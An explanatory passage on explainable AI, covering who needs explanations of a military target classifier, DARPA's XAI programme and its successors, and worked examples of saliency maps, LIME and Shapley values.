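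The creators want to improve the classifier, so they need explanations and access to its workings across thousands of photographs. Data-subjects may want to know how their data affect decisions about other people, or to have the data deleted. Deleting data immediately changes a model that labels each new case by looking up the most similar stored ones, but a neural network stays the same until someone retrains it. A classifier trained only on pictures of vehicles may have no data-subjects, while a system that rates phone owners by their contacts and movements could have a great many, few of whom would know that it uses their data.

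The tribunal needs the explanation that existed when the commander gave the order. Tomsett and colleagues say that the system must either store its explanations with its decisions or be able to generate identical ones later. Otherwise, jurors could see a clear saliency map from an improved method and blame the commander for ignoring something that nobody had shown her. Jurors may also want to test alternatives, such as whether the label would have changed if the long tube had been missing. For that they need the model exactly as it was on the day of the strike. Engineers therefore have to plan beforehand how to preserve both the explanations and the model, which may be very costly for a model that keeps learning.

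### When the decision-subject is an enemy

The truck's crew would also benefit from an explanation. Tomsett and colleagues observe that the enemy may want to know how to avoid detection "to prevent being shot", but they leave the conflict with the other roles "as an exercise for the reader". If the classifier relies on the launch rail, knowing this helps the analyst check the label, but it would also help the crew decide what to cover.

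In the treatment scenario, the goals are mostly compatible. The researchers debated whether the executor was the doctor, who acts on the system's advice and is responsible for the treatment, or the patient, parent or guardian who ultimately accepts or refuses it. Either way, the patient has a claim to an explanation because the decision concerns her body, and the doctor loses little except time by giving one.

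The loan scenario lies between the two. The applicant may want to challenge a refusal, which European data protection law allows for some automated decisions, or to learn how to get a lower risk score. The lender may worry that she will game the system. How far that worry is justified depends on which information the model uses. If she learns that her debts raised the score and pays them off, she becomes a safer borrower and both sides gain. But if the model favours morning applications, knowing this lets her lower her score without becoming safer.

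Almost everything the launcher's crew could learn is of the second kind, since a launcher is just as dangerous under a tarpaulin. The crew can also learn from explanations meant for others. DAIS ITA's *Efficient Attacks Using Side-channels* reports that an attacker who sees explanations as well as labels needs fewer queries to find inputs that fool a model. The researchers proposed a defence that limits this advantage.

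But the decision-subject in this scenario is the target "or agent identified as the target", which includes the driver of a fuel truck that the classifier has mislabelled. He has a stronger claim to an explanation than any loan applicant, but an explanation after the strike is useless to him, and the commander cannot send him one beforehand because she does not know that he is the wrong man. The analyst and commander have to use the explanation on his behalf before the strike, and the tribunal has to do so afterwards. The need to keep secrets from an enemy is therefore a good reason to restrict who receives an explanation, but one should still be produced.

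### One explanation in three layers

Separate explanations for each role could contradict one another. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, proposed a single explanation object, a package of data from which each recipient takes the parts he or she needs. It has three layers, which for the truck might contain the following:

- **Traceability** ties the explanation to the model's internal states, to show that the system "did the thing right". This layer could hold a saliency map calculated from the network's own weights, with a bright patch over the truck's bed.
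- **Justification** connects those features with concepts that people use, to show that the system "did the right thing". Here the patch could carry the words "launch rail".
- **Assurance** refers to policy and gives confidence that the system "does the right thing" more generally. This layer could hold tests on fuel trucks carrying long pipes, none of which the classifier mistook for launchers, and the rule stating what evidence a strike requires.

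Traceability here means something narrower than being able to reconstruct from records how a system was built and reached its output. In Preece and colleagues' example of a wildlife monitor, the layers contain a map of the pixels behind the label "gorilla", the names of the gorilla features in those pixels, and examples showing that the system does not label people as gorillas.

Preece and colleagues expect developers and theorists to use mainly the first layer, developers and users the second, and users and people concerned with ethics the third. In the strike example, the analyst would normally open the justification and check the saliency map if the label looked odd. The commander would want the justification and the assurance, and the tribunal would want all three layers as they were on the day of the strike.

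The links between the layers are the main advance over a free-standing sentence. "It has a launch rail" can be true of the truck even if the score depended on tyre tracks, but in the layered object those words must refer to something the first layer marks. This narrows the gap between the sentence and what the network used, but some gap remains because a saliency map only marks a place in the picture. The patch over the rail also contains the rail's shadow, so whoever names the patch has to guess which of them the network used. Preece and colleagues also warn that many methods of making such maps are unstable or unreliable, and a mistake in the first layer would carry over into the others.

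The content of the third layer is less settled. In the gorilla example it concerns the system's behaviour over many images, but Preece and Cerutti use it for a single scene. A camera in a public marketplace picks up apparently violent movement, while microphones record rhythmic chanting. Together these indicate a harmless local dance, though recognising it may take someone who knows the area. The assurance layer records that the system considered both harmless and aggressive explanations of the movement. A commander could reasonably want either kind of assurance, so a contract should specify which one the supplier must provide.

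*An Experimentation Platform for Explainable Coalition Situational Understanding* (Barrett-Powell, Furby and colleagues, 2020) describes software that the alliance also built to try out these ideas. The software, called the Situational Understanding Explorer, shows sensors on a city map, each with the flag of the country that owns it. Coloured circles mark detected events, with red for a strong belief that something important is happening. For a detected shooting, the user sees a video with red highlights on the gunman and none on a man walking past. The software can also show which parts of the soundtrack mattered, but here it selected the video because the images had influenced the detection more. Two demonstrations with recordings from live exercises showed that the software worked. Its benefit to users was still a hypothesis in 2020, when the researchers were planning experiments on whether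 layered explanations help people in newly formed coalition teams.

### Time, bandwidth and allies' secrets

The full explanation may never reach the person who needs it. Tomsett and colleagues expect coalition networks to be slow and unreliable, with software running on low-power devices near the front. If a saliency map has a million pixels of one byte each and the radio link carries 100,000 bits per second, the uncompressed map takes 80 seconds to send, while the sentence "it has a launch rail" takes less than a hundredth of a second. On a poor link, the commander would probably get the sentence without the evidence that connects it to the classifier.

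The alliance's real-time tool, Selective Relevance, reduces the load by highlighting only the most relevant and fast-changing parts of a video or sound recording. It runs on a small processor near the sensor and displays explanations continuously, so a user learning an unfamiliar system does not have to stop and ask for them, though she still has to find time to look at them.

Allies also keep secrets from one another. In *Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams*, Braines, Cerutti and colleagues (2020) describe a country that wants live video from an ally's drone, but the ally cannot disclose the drone's location. They planned software that would negotiate access on agreed terms, such as a time delay. The delay protects the drone, but a truck in the video may have left by the time the video arrives.

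Explanations can also reveal sensitive information. Tomsett and colleagues suggest giving each role a different level of access, for instance by withholding training examples that resemble the input but would reveal personal data. For a military classifier, those examples could also reveal what an ally has photographed and from where. Yet DAIS ITA's *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems* reports that users preferred explanation by example for images, audio and sensor data. Allies may therefore be least willing to share the kind of explanation that users prefer. Saliency maps are not a safe substitute, because explanations calculated from a network's gradients can help an outsider work out whether a particular input was in the training set (Shokri, 2021).

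### Are six roles too few?

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that grouping people by role mixes up what they know with what they need. "Executor" covers both the doctor and the patient in the treatment scenario, although they differ greatly in medical knowledge and make different decisions. Roles also appear fixed, whereas an analyst's needs may change after a month of using the same classifier.

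Suresh and colleagues therefore describe people's knowledge separately from their needs. Knowledge can be formal (learned through study), instrumental (learned by using tools) or personal (gained from experience). Each type can concern machine learning, the subject matter of the data, or the wider social and physical setting, which gives nine combinations. The analyst who distrusted the camouflage would have ranked near the bottom of a scale from "novice" to "expert" in machine learning. She may have had no formal knowledge of the field, but she knew things about enemy vehicles that the creators did not.

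Their account of needs has three levels: the long-term goals of understanding and trust; seven objectives, such as improving a model, acting on its output or contesting a decision; and five tasks, such as assessing the reliability of one prediction. A task can serve several objectives. The commander has to assess the reliability of "missile launcher, 0.93" before she gives an order, and a lawyer for the dead driver's family would have to do the same to contest that order, so both could use much of the same evidence.

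The alliance's later work supports the objection. Braines and colleagues describe a "system designer" who has to adapt ready-made models quickly to a new operation. In their example, a model trained on general human activities is applied to footage from a nightclub camera and keeps detecting shot put and hammer throwing. The designer marks both as normal for that camera, so that other software ignores them. Tomsett and colleagues' definition of creators covers this designer, because it includes people who deploy a system. But system designers don't need deep technical expertise and don't have time to retrain the model, so an explanation written for the engineers who trained it would probably not help them much.

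Roles are still needed when knowledge is separated from needs. None of the seven objectives covers an enemy who wants to evade the system, and the enemy's expertise does not affect whether they should receive an explanation. A person's role determines whether they are accountable for a decision and what information they may see. But their knowledge is a better guide than their role to the form an explanation should take, and their task is a better guide to its content.

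Designers should therefore choose an explanation method late in the process. *A Systematic Method to Understand Requirements for Explainable AI (XAI) Systems* (Hall, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) presents a five-step procedure, developed with the aircraft manufacturer Airbus, for determining what explanations a system requires and how far existing methods can supply them. Winikoff argues that current transparency standards are too general to specify these requirements and offers a scoresheet based on the needs of different stakeholders. For the truck classifier, a usable requirement might read: "Within 30 seconds, an analyst without training in machine learning can tell whether the label depended on the vehicle or its background. The system stores what the analyst saw for a tribunal and sends no training photographs to allies." Engineers could test a system against each part of that requirement.

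## DARPA's Explainable AI programme and its successors

DARPA planned its Explainable AI (XAI) programme around an end user who depends on a system's recommendations or actions and therefore needs to know the reasons for them. Of the six roles described above, this definition includes the operator and often the executor, but not the tribunal or the driver of the truck. The agency began planning in 2015, spent a year surveying researchers, called for proposals in August 2016 and funded the work from May 2017 to 2021.

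Gunning and Aha give DARPA's definition of explainable AI as systems that can give users the rationale for an output, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and show users what behaviour to expect in future. The sentence "it has a launch rail" could at best provide the rationale. To meet the other two requirements, the truck classifier would also have to give the analyst a warning that it often fails on vehicles under netting, and enough information to guess how it will classify tomorrow's photographs.

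DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable", "comprehensible" and "transparent" because it wanted to make systems understandable through effective explanations, and because its researchers were interested in the psychology of explaining. This choice meant that the teams had to test their systems on people, since a model would still fail if an engineer could read every step but the analyst learned nothing from it.

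### The assumed trade-off

The programme's managers started from the belief that the most accurate models are the hardest to explain. Gunning's briefing to bidders in August 2016 included a chart that plotted prediction accuracy against explainability. It showed deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable, and decision trees as the reverse. DARPA wanted methods that would make models more explainable without making them less accurate.

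The chart was labelled "notional", and nobody had measured where the techniques belonged on it. Accuracy can be measured, for example as the percentage of photographs labelled correctly, but researchers had no agreed way to measure explainability. In a later retrospective, the programme's managers and chief evaluator defended the assumption as consistent with research results at the time (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, *Applied AI Letters*). The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has called it a myth.

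Whether or not the assumption was correct, it determined what DARPA funded. The managers did not expect any single method to be both the most accurate and the easiest to explain, so they funded a portfolio. It was meant to give users who needed accuracy deep networks that were easier to explain, and users who needed explanations interpretable models that were more accurate than before.

### Three strategies

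One strategy, deep explanation, changes the neural network so that it learns features people can name, or produces explanations along with its outputs. Raytheon BBN, a defence research company, used it in a system that answered questions about pictures and video. Its engineers matched individual units in the network with concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When those units responded to a picture, the system could generate the explanation "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". The design also included highlighted regions of the picture, similar cases from the training data and reasons for rejecting other answers. The explanations can only include concepts for which the network has a unit, so a truck classifier that had learned no unit for launch rails could not include them in its explanation.

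The second strategy, interpretable models, is to train a model whose structure people can follow. A team led by the University of Texas at Dallas worked with tractable probabilistic logic models, which combine logical structure with probabilities. "Tractable" means a computer can answer questions about those probabilities in reasonable time. Decision trees belong to this family, but the team extended it to harder tasks, such as recognising activities in cooking videos. Users could inspect the model, correct it and suggest other explanations.

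Model induction leaves the trained model as it is and experiments on it to build a second, more understandable model of its behaviour. Charles River Analytics, a research company, tried this on a network that detects pedestrians. Its software searched the network's inner layers for concepts that a user had named. It then removed or restored each concept, recorded how the output changed, built a causal model from the results and presented that model as a narrative. Suppose removing "launch rail" from the truck classifier's inner layers lowered the launcher score from 0.93 to 0.40, while removing "shadow" lowered it only to 0.92. The narrative would give the rail as the main reason for the score. But the second model only approximates the network, so its narrative will be wrong where the two differ.

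### Intelligence analysis and autonomy

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes two problem areas that DARPA set the teams, each pairing a branch of machine learning with a military need. One was intelligence analysis, in which a classifier picks out events in large amounts of video, images and text; the programme's example was "two trucks performing a loading activity". Such classifiers raise many false alarms, and the analyst has to decide which findings to report.

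The other area, autonomy, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. An operator sends a simulated drone on a series of missions. Afterwards the system explains what the drone did, and the operator decides which tasks to give it next. The analyst needs an explanation of the output in front of her, whereas the operator uses explanations of past missions to predict what the drone will do on future missions.

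Gunning and Aha list what the 11 developer teams set out to build:

| Lead organisation | System | Problem area |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Networks that also produce visual and written explanations | Both |
| Charles River Analytics | Causal models made by experimenting on trained networks | Both |
| University of California, Los Angeles | Graphs that break scenes and tasks into parts, causes and goals | Both |
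| Oregon State University | Game-playing agents with an interface for exploring their decisions | Autonomy |
| Palo Alto Research Center | A simulated drone whose flight path divides into explainable segments | Autonomy |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Tools that trace an agent's behaviour to the training data behind it | Autonomy |
| SRI International | Answers about images and video, with the visual evidence for them | Analysis |
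| Raytheon BBN | Networks whose units match named concepts | Analysis |
| University of Texas at Dallas | Probabilistic logic models of human activities | Analysis |
| Texas A&M University | Simple models that imitate deep ones | Analysis |
| Rutgers University | A few training examples, chosen to teach users what a model infers | Analysis |

### The plan and the changes to it

Each developer team had to include specialists in both machine learning and human-computer interaction. In his briefing, Gunning expected each team's budget to be $800,000 to $2 million a year, or about $35 million to $88 million in total for 11 teams over four years. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation. The US Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

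The teams were to demonstrate their systems on problems of their own choice for the first 18 months, then on common test problems set by the evaluator for the remaining 30. In its briefing, DARPA told bidders to avoid "unique, tailored problems for each research project" and to think of problems that might grow into an open international competition.

The common problems never came about. According to Gunning and colleagues, it quickly became clear that exploring many approaches across many kinds of problem would be more valuable. That may have been sensible for such early research, but when one team explained a strategy game and another explained answers about photographs, nobody could tell which explanation method was better, even if both teams showed that users had improved. The programme therefore could not fill in the chart it had started from.

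A team under Eric Vorm at the Naval Research Laboratory introduced an "explanation scoring system" in place of common problems. Despite its name, it graded the design of user studies, covering the task, participants, hypothesis, data collection and analysis. A high score meant that the experiment was sound, whatever its results.

DARPA gave up a second goal, a computational model of explanation. It had asked the psychology team for software that would predict how good and how effective an explanation would be, and the team was to check those predictions against the developers' results. Engineers could then have compared designs quickly without recruiting participants. Gunning and colleagues concede that this goal "proved to be a bridge too far". IHMC instead delivered descriptive models, which researchers can use to decide what to measure but not to predict how well an explanation will work.

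### The Florida model and its five measures

IHMC's model describes how an explanation affects a user's behaviour. The user receives a recommendation with an explanation, and the explanation changes her mental model, which is her understanding of how the system works and when it fails. A better mental model should improve her performance at the task. It should also replace her initial trust or mistrust with appropriate trust, so that she relies on the system when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. IHMC expected that passive reading would not be enough for this, and that users would have to explore the system's behaviour in borderline cases, including ways someone could fool it.

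The evaluators attached a measure to each stage:

- Explanation goodness: how well the explanation meets criteria set in advance, before any user judges it.
- Explanation satisfaction: how complete, useful and accurate users feel it to be.
- Mental model: how well users understand the system and can predict what it will do in new situations.
- Task performance: how well users do the job that the system supports.
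- Appropriate trust and reliance: how well users know when to accept its output and when not to.

The five measures can disagree. An analyst might find a saliency map clear and complete, and so rate it highly for satisfaction, yet accept more wrong labels than before. None of the measures directly tests whether an explanation is faithful to the model, since users can only judge how accurate an explanation seems.

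Gunning and Aha also set out four experimental conditions. Users work with an explainable system that gives all, some or none of its explanations, or with a standard system that cannot produce any. Comparing full explanations with none isolates their effect, because the model is the same. Leaving some out shows which of them matter. If the explainable system does worse without explanations than the standard system, building in explainability has reduced accuracy.

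About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 took part on their own, many of them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Large samples make small effects easier to detect, but people recruited this way seldom have an analyst's training or face consequences like those an analyst faces.

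### Explaining a game-playing agent

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) reports a study that Oregon State University ran in September and October 2018. The 124 participants included no computer science students and no one who had taken a course in AI. Each watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it controlled a tank and chose what to attack in one of four quadrants. The agent gained points for hitting enemies and lost points when it or its friends took damage.

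For every possible attack, the agent estimates the points it can expect from then on. The researchers trained it to keep separate estimates for six types of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a).

Here s is the state of the game, a is an action, and each term on the right is the expected score from one type of reward. The agent takes the action with the highest total. Suppose it expects 150 points from enemy losses and −70 from friendly losses if it attacks a large fort, a total of 80, and 110 and −10 if it attacks a small fort, a total of 100. The agent attacks the small fort. Plotting the separate estimates as bars shows that it does so to avoid friendly losses, which answers the contrastive question "why not the large fort?".

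The second type of explanation was a set of saliency maps. To make them, the researchers' software altered one object at a time, for instance by turning an enemy into a friend or changing the object's health by 30%, and recorded how much each estimate changed. The objects that changed an estimate most appeared brightest.

One group of participants saw the bars, one saw the maps, one saw both, and one saw only the game. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its move with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made its decisions. The researchers marked these descriptions against four facts about the agent, such as its preference for large, healthy targets.

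People who saw both explanations wrote better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). If the explanations had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large in about one in 200 experiments. The published variances imply a difference of about 23 points, where 100 is full marks for the four facts. Neither type of explanation improved the descriptions significantly on its own.

At three of the 14 decisions, however, the group with both explanations predicted the agent's choice worst and the group with none predicted it best. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to overload. They suggest that some people with reward bars and maps tried to weigh everything they had seen, while people with neither applied a simple rule that happened to be right. At two other decisions, no group beat random guessing among the four quadrants, and no group showed signs of improving with practice.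 Both groups with reward bars did predict better at the three decisions involving enemy tanks, which the agent ignored unless there was nothing else to attack. But people who saw the bars also reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only the maps.

The "mental model" measure covers both describing an agent and predicting what it will do, so a team that reported only one of them could have claimed a success or a failure, depending on which it reported. Prediction matters more to a commander. The participants were mostly engineering and science students. They had up to eight minutes for most decisions, but those given both explanations still felt pressed for time, and overload would presumably be worse at a headquarters.

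In the same study, an explanation also exposed a fault in the agent. The bars showed that the agent predicted heavy penalties for harming its friends, even when it was about to attack an enemy. During training it had sometimes chosen actions at random, including attacks on friends, and its estimates still accounted for such attacks after the random choices had stopped. Only eight participants noticed this "paranoia". All eight had seen the bars, but most of the participants who saw them did not notice the fault.

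### A car that takes advice

Berkeley's team studied systems that users can correct as well as question. *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2020) presents a driving model that uses language as a step between perception and control. One part describes the scene ("the road is wet"), another turns the description into a command ("slow down"), and a controller plans the next three seconds of driving in line with that command. The command therefore helps to cause the car's behaviour, unlike an explanation that a second model writes afterwards.

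Training reduces the sum of three errors: the distance between the planned path and a human driver's, mistakes in the description, and mistakes in the command. Because the description and the controller use the same internal features, learning to mention a stop sign also pushes the model to use it when steering.

This is the programme's clearest case of training for explanation improving performance. When the model also received the car's current speed, adding the descriptions and learned rules cut the median path error from 1.35 to 0.81 metres. Without speed data, the error fell only from 2.28 to 2.14 metres. A better vision component reduced the error further, to 0.65 metres with speed data and 1.93 without, but engineers had already trained that component on another collection of street scenes, so this improvement is little evidence about the effect of explanation. All these figures measure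 how closely the model imitates recorded human driving, which is not quite the same as driving safely.

Kim and colleagues then moved the model into a driving simulator and asked 20 people how much they trusted it, on a scale from 1 to 5. The model failed to stop at red lights in heavy rain and at stop markings, but it failed less often when someone told it "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign". Seeing the model's visual and written explanations raised people's trust slightly. Seeing it accept advice raised their trust by a margin the researchers call significant.

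The people who saw the advice also saw the car drive better, so their trust may have come from the improvement rather than the chance to advise. The study also did not measure whether their trust was appropriate. A passenger who trusts the car more after advising it about one red light could be badly wrong to trust it at the next one without advice.

### What the managers concluded

Gunning and colleagues call the Berkeley result "intriguing" and predict that systems that both give and take explanations will be key to closer work between people and AI. Twenty people's ratings in a simulator are thin support for that prediction. They are more careful about accuracy. They report evidence that explainability can improve performance, because explanations give the training algorithm extra information to learn from, but add that this may not hold in every case. Berkeley's path errors are consistent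 with that account. This one counterexample shows that explainability doesn't always reduce accuracy, but not how often engineers will face that trade-off.

They also write that the programme "demonstrated definitively" the importance of carefully designed user studies. The Oregon experiment supports this, since a satisfaction questionnaire would have missed the bad predictions. But this is a finding about how to test explanations. The programme's original goal was for users to understand, appropriately trust and effectively manage their systems, and the retrospective gives no overall figure for how often explanations improved users' decisions. Such a figure would have been hard to calculate without common test problems. All four authors had managed, evaluated or supported the programme, so they were also judging their own work.

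DARPA's Explainable AI programme found no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. It concluded that software able to adapt its explanations to a wide range of users was still far off. Ordinary developers still needed measures of effectiveness that they could apply easily, which the programme had not produced after four years and studies involving 12,700 participants.

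### The toolkit

In 2016 DARPA promised a library of software that others could develop further for military or commercial use. The result was the XAI Toolkit (XAITK), a public website that gathers the teams' code, papers and reports, the lessons of the programme, and a record of how DARPA organised the research. Gunning and colleagues intended it for anyone who has to check an AI system before and during use. For example, one of the programme's tools helps engineers find poisoned training data, which someone has altered on purpose to corrupt the model.

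That intention brought the work close to the Pentagon's testers. In May 2022 the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees the testing of US weapons under realistic conditions, published a short profile of the programme. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022) repeats DARPA's aims but reports no test that used the tools. It is evidence of official interest but falls well short of showing that an explanation method ever helped testers pass or fail a weapon.

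### Explanations as evidence

Some contractors from DARPA's programme later worked on HIATUS, a programme to identify who wrote anonymous texts and to help other writers hide their identity. It was started by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies. IARPA planned HIATUS to run for 42 months, ending in March 2026 (SAM Daily, 2022). Of the six lead organisations named by ExecutiveBiz, Charles River Analytics, Raytheon BBN and SRI International had each led a team in DARPA's programme.

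HIATUS requires a narrower kind of explanation than DARPA did. The US General Services Administration summarises it as "What is the evidence of authorship?". If a system attributes two letters to one person because both misspell the same rare word, an investigator can check the letters for that word. This makes the justification easy to check, but finding the word does not prove that the model relied on it. Researchers have therefore also worked on the models' internal representations of style, as Alshomary's *Explainability for Authorship Attribution Analysis* describes.

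The programme's two aims also conflict. An author who sees a list of the habits that identify them can change those habits, just as the truck's crew could learn from the analyst's explanation what to cover. IARPA considers this an advantage and treats attribution and privacy as parts of one problem, because it wants to protect some authors as well as expose others. Nobody on the analyst's side wants to help the crew.

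### From user studies to proofs

DARPA turned towards systems with reasoning built in. When it launched Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), DARPA (2022) complained that learned models lacked "transparency, interpretability, and robustness". Systems that reason with symbols and rules allow stronger assurance, meaning justified confidence that they will behave as intended, but they handle real-world uncertainty badly. ANSR combines learned models with symbolic reasoning. DARPA announced the programme's teams in September 2023.

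The new programme, ANSR, also changed the intended basis for trust. Its manager, Alvaro Velasquez, described trust informally in DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) as confidence in a system's ability to perform "an underspecified task". The earlier programme had tried to give users enough insight to decide when to rely on a system, whereas ANSR gives engineers more responsibility for establishing grounds for confidence before the system reaches a user. SRI International took part in both programmes, and its *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* lists robustness to adversarial changes among ANSR's requirements. DARPA had also run a separate programme, GARD, on defences against such attacks. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (July 2025) still described ANSR as research towards DARPA's older goal of machines that can reason through unfamiliar problems.

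The latest programme, Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA), goes further in the same direction. DARPA's *CLARA* criticises the common practice of adding reasoning software to a large language model, because it gives only weak assurance. DARPA wants learning and logic to share one structure, so that a computer can prove that each answer follows from stated rules and facts. The programme's manager, Grosof (2026), defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability" and lists targeting, logistics and wargaming among the possible uses. One of his examples is a rule against attacking a target too close to a school bus.

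Such a system might reason about the truck as follows: the vehicle is a missile launcher; the rules permit strikes on launchers unless a school bus is near; there is no school bus within the set distance; therefore the rules permit a strike. A commander or a tribunal could check every line. But if the first line comes from an ordinary classifier, the proof takes that line as given. A fuel truck labelled as a launcher, or a school bus the classifier missed, would cause no error in the logic. CLARA's harder goal is to extend the logic into the learned components. Grosof points to early methods that train a neural network and a set of probabilistic rules together, and to networks that must reach their conclusions through concepts people can name.

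The teams must meet numerical targets. Their systems must be fully verifiable and make no more errors than the best existing ones, so DARPA no longer accepts lower accuracy in exchange for explanation. The explanations must have levels that a reader can open for more detail, with an "unfolding expansion" of at most 10, which limits how much the proof grows as the reader opens them. A computer could check these properties of the proof without a reader.

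A prospective bidder asked whether proofs would be enough to establish "strong explainability to humans", or whether teams should plan for the ethical review that experiments on people require. DARPA (2026) replied that it did not expect the development teams to need such reviews, though the independent evaluators may still test CLARA's explanations on users. In the earlier programme, by contrast, Gunning and Aha held that only experiments with people could establish whether an explanation works. MYCIN's traces, which were exact but often unhelpful, support their view.

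CLARA has had little time to produce results. In an amendment, DARPA (2026) moved the planned start to 22 June 2026, and the first phase lasts 15 months, until about September 2027.

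## Whether an explanation is true of the model

A saliency map of the truck shows a bright patch over the launch rail. The analyst knows that launchers have rails, so she accepts the label. Suppose engineers test the classifier by painting the rail out of the photograph. The launcher score falls from 0.93 to 0.60, but the label stays the same. They put the rail back and replace the desert behind the truck with plain grey. The score falls to 0.20 and the label changes to "fuel truck". Nearly every launcher in the training photographs stood in a desert, and the classifier relied mainly on the desert background.

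In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that nobody can assess faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need one. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it.

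Better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that supposedly marks the words behind a model's output. It actually marks random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to reject outputs with marked punctuation and would make fewer errors, although the marks did not show which words led to the output. The program would score well on the measure δ described earlier, which compares errors before and after an explanation.

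Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to be unfaithful for some inputs. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. For the truck, engineers need to know whether the map can show if the model relied on the vehicle or the background, which depends on how they made the map.

### Gradient saliency

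*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* applied the simplest kind of saliency map to deep image classifiers in 2013. The map uses the gradient, a list of slopes showing how much the score changes for a tiny change in each input. For the function f = 3x₁ − x₂, the gradient is (3, −1) whatever the inputs are. In a neural network, the slopes differ between photographs, so engineers calculate them for each one. They start from the launcher score and work backwards through the layers, multiplying and adding slopes until they reach the pixels. One backward pass gives the slope for every pixel, and engineers colour the pixels with the steepest slopes most brightly.

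Even a correctly calculated map of this kind can mislead an analyst who wants to know about objects, because it shows the effect of single pixels. Suppose that brightening one rail pixel by one step raises the launcher score before softmax by 0.00005, while brightening one desert pixel raises it by only 0.000001. The rail pixels will look 50 times as important. But if the rail covers 2,000 pixels and the desert 600,000, brightening the whole rail adds 0.1 to the score, while brightening the whole desert adds 0.6.

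Gradients also miss evidence that has reached its full effect. If a rail half as bright would have produced the same score, the slope at the rail is zero, even though removing the rail altogether might change the label. Researchers have devised several variants to deal with this and with the speckled look of raw gradient maps:

- Integrated gradients averages the slopes over a series of images between a blank "baseline" and the photograph, then multiplies by the difference between the two.
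- SmoothGrad averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the photograph.
- Guided backpropagation discards negative slopes on the way back through the network.
- Grad-CAM works on a late layer, whose units respond to larger patterns. As the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it, the software averages the slopes for each group of units, uses the averages as weights, adds up the groups' responses and keeps the positive part. The result is a coarse, smooth patch.

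### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME), which needs no access to the weights. For a photograph, the procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the launcher score.
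4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the presence or absence of a few patches.

The fitted model g minimises the weighted sum of squared errors,

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

where z is a copy, π(z) its weight and f(z) the classifier's score for it. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

With only two patches, the rail and the background, there are four possible copies. Suppose the score is 0.93 with both visible, 0.60 with only the background, 0.20 with only the rail and 0.10 with neither, and that a copy's weight halves with each patch removed. The best fit then gives the rail a coefficient of about 0.25 and the background about 0.65, so in this case LIME would have highlighted the desert background for the analyst.

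Ribeiro and colleagues tested a very similar case on people. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It called an animal a wolf whenever the bottom of the picture showed snow or a light background. They showed ten of its outputs to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After seeing LIME's patches, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

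"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, tested the method on simple text classifiers that were trained to use at most ten words for any one review. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. A large image network is harder to approximate, and LIME cannot express some causes. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", greying out patches will not reveal that the tint mattered. LIME could likewise miss that a classifier was responding to the yellowish light of a desert rather than to the sand. It was also slow in 2016, taking about ten minutes to explain one output of a large image network.

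### Shapley values

The third method borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each member receives the average amount that he or she adds, taken over every order in which the team could assemble. For a model, the members are features of the input and the winnings are the score. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

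where n is the number of features, v(S) is the score when only the features in the set S are present, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

With two features, each fraction is ½. Using the same four scores as before:

- Rail: ½ × (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.93 − 0.60) = 0.215
- Background: ½ × (0.60 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.93 − 0.20) = 0.615

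The two values add up to 0.83, the difference between the full score of 0.93 and the score of 0.10 with neither feature.

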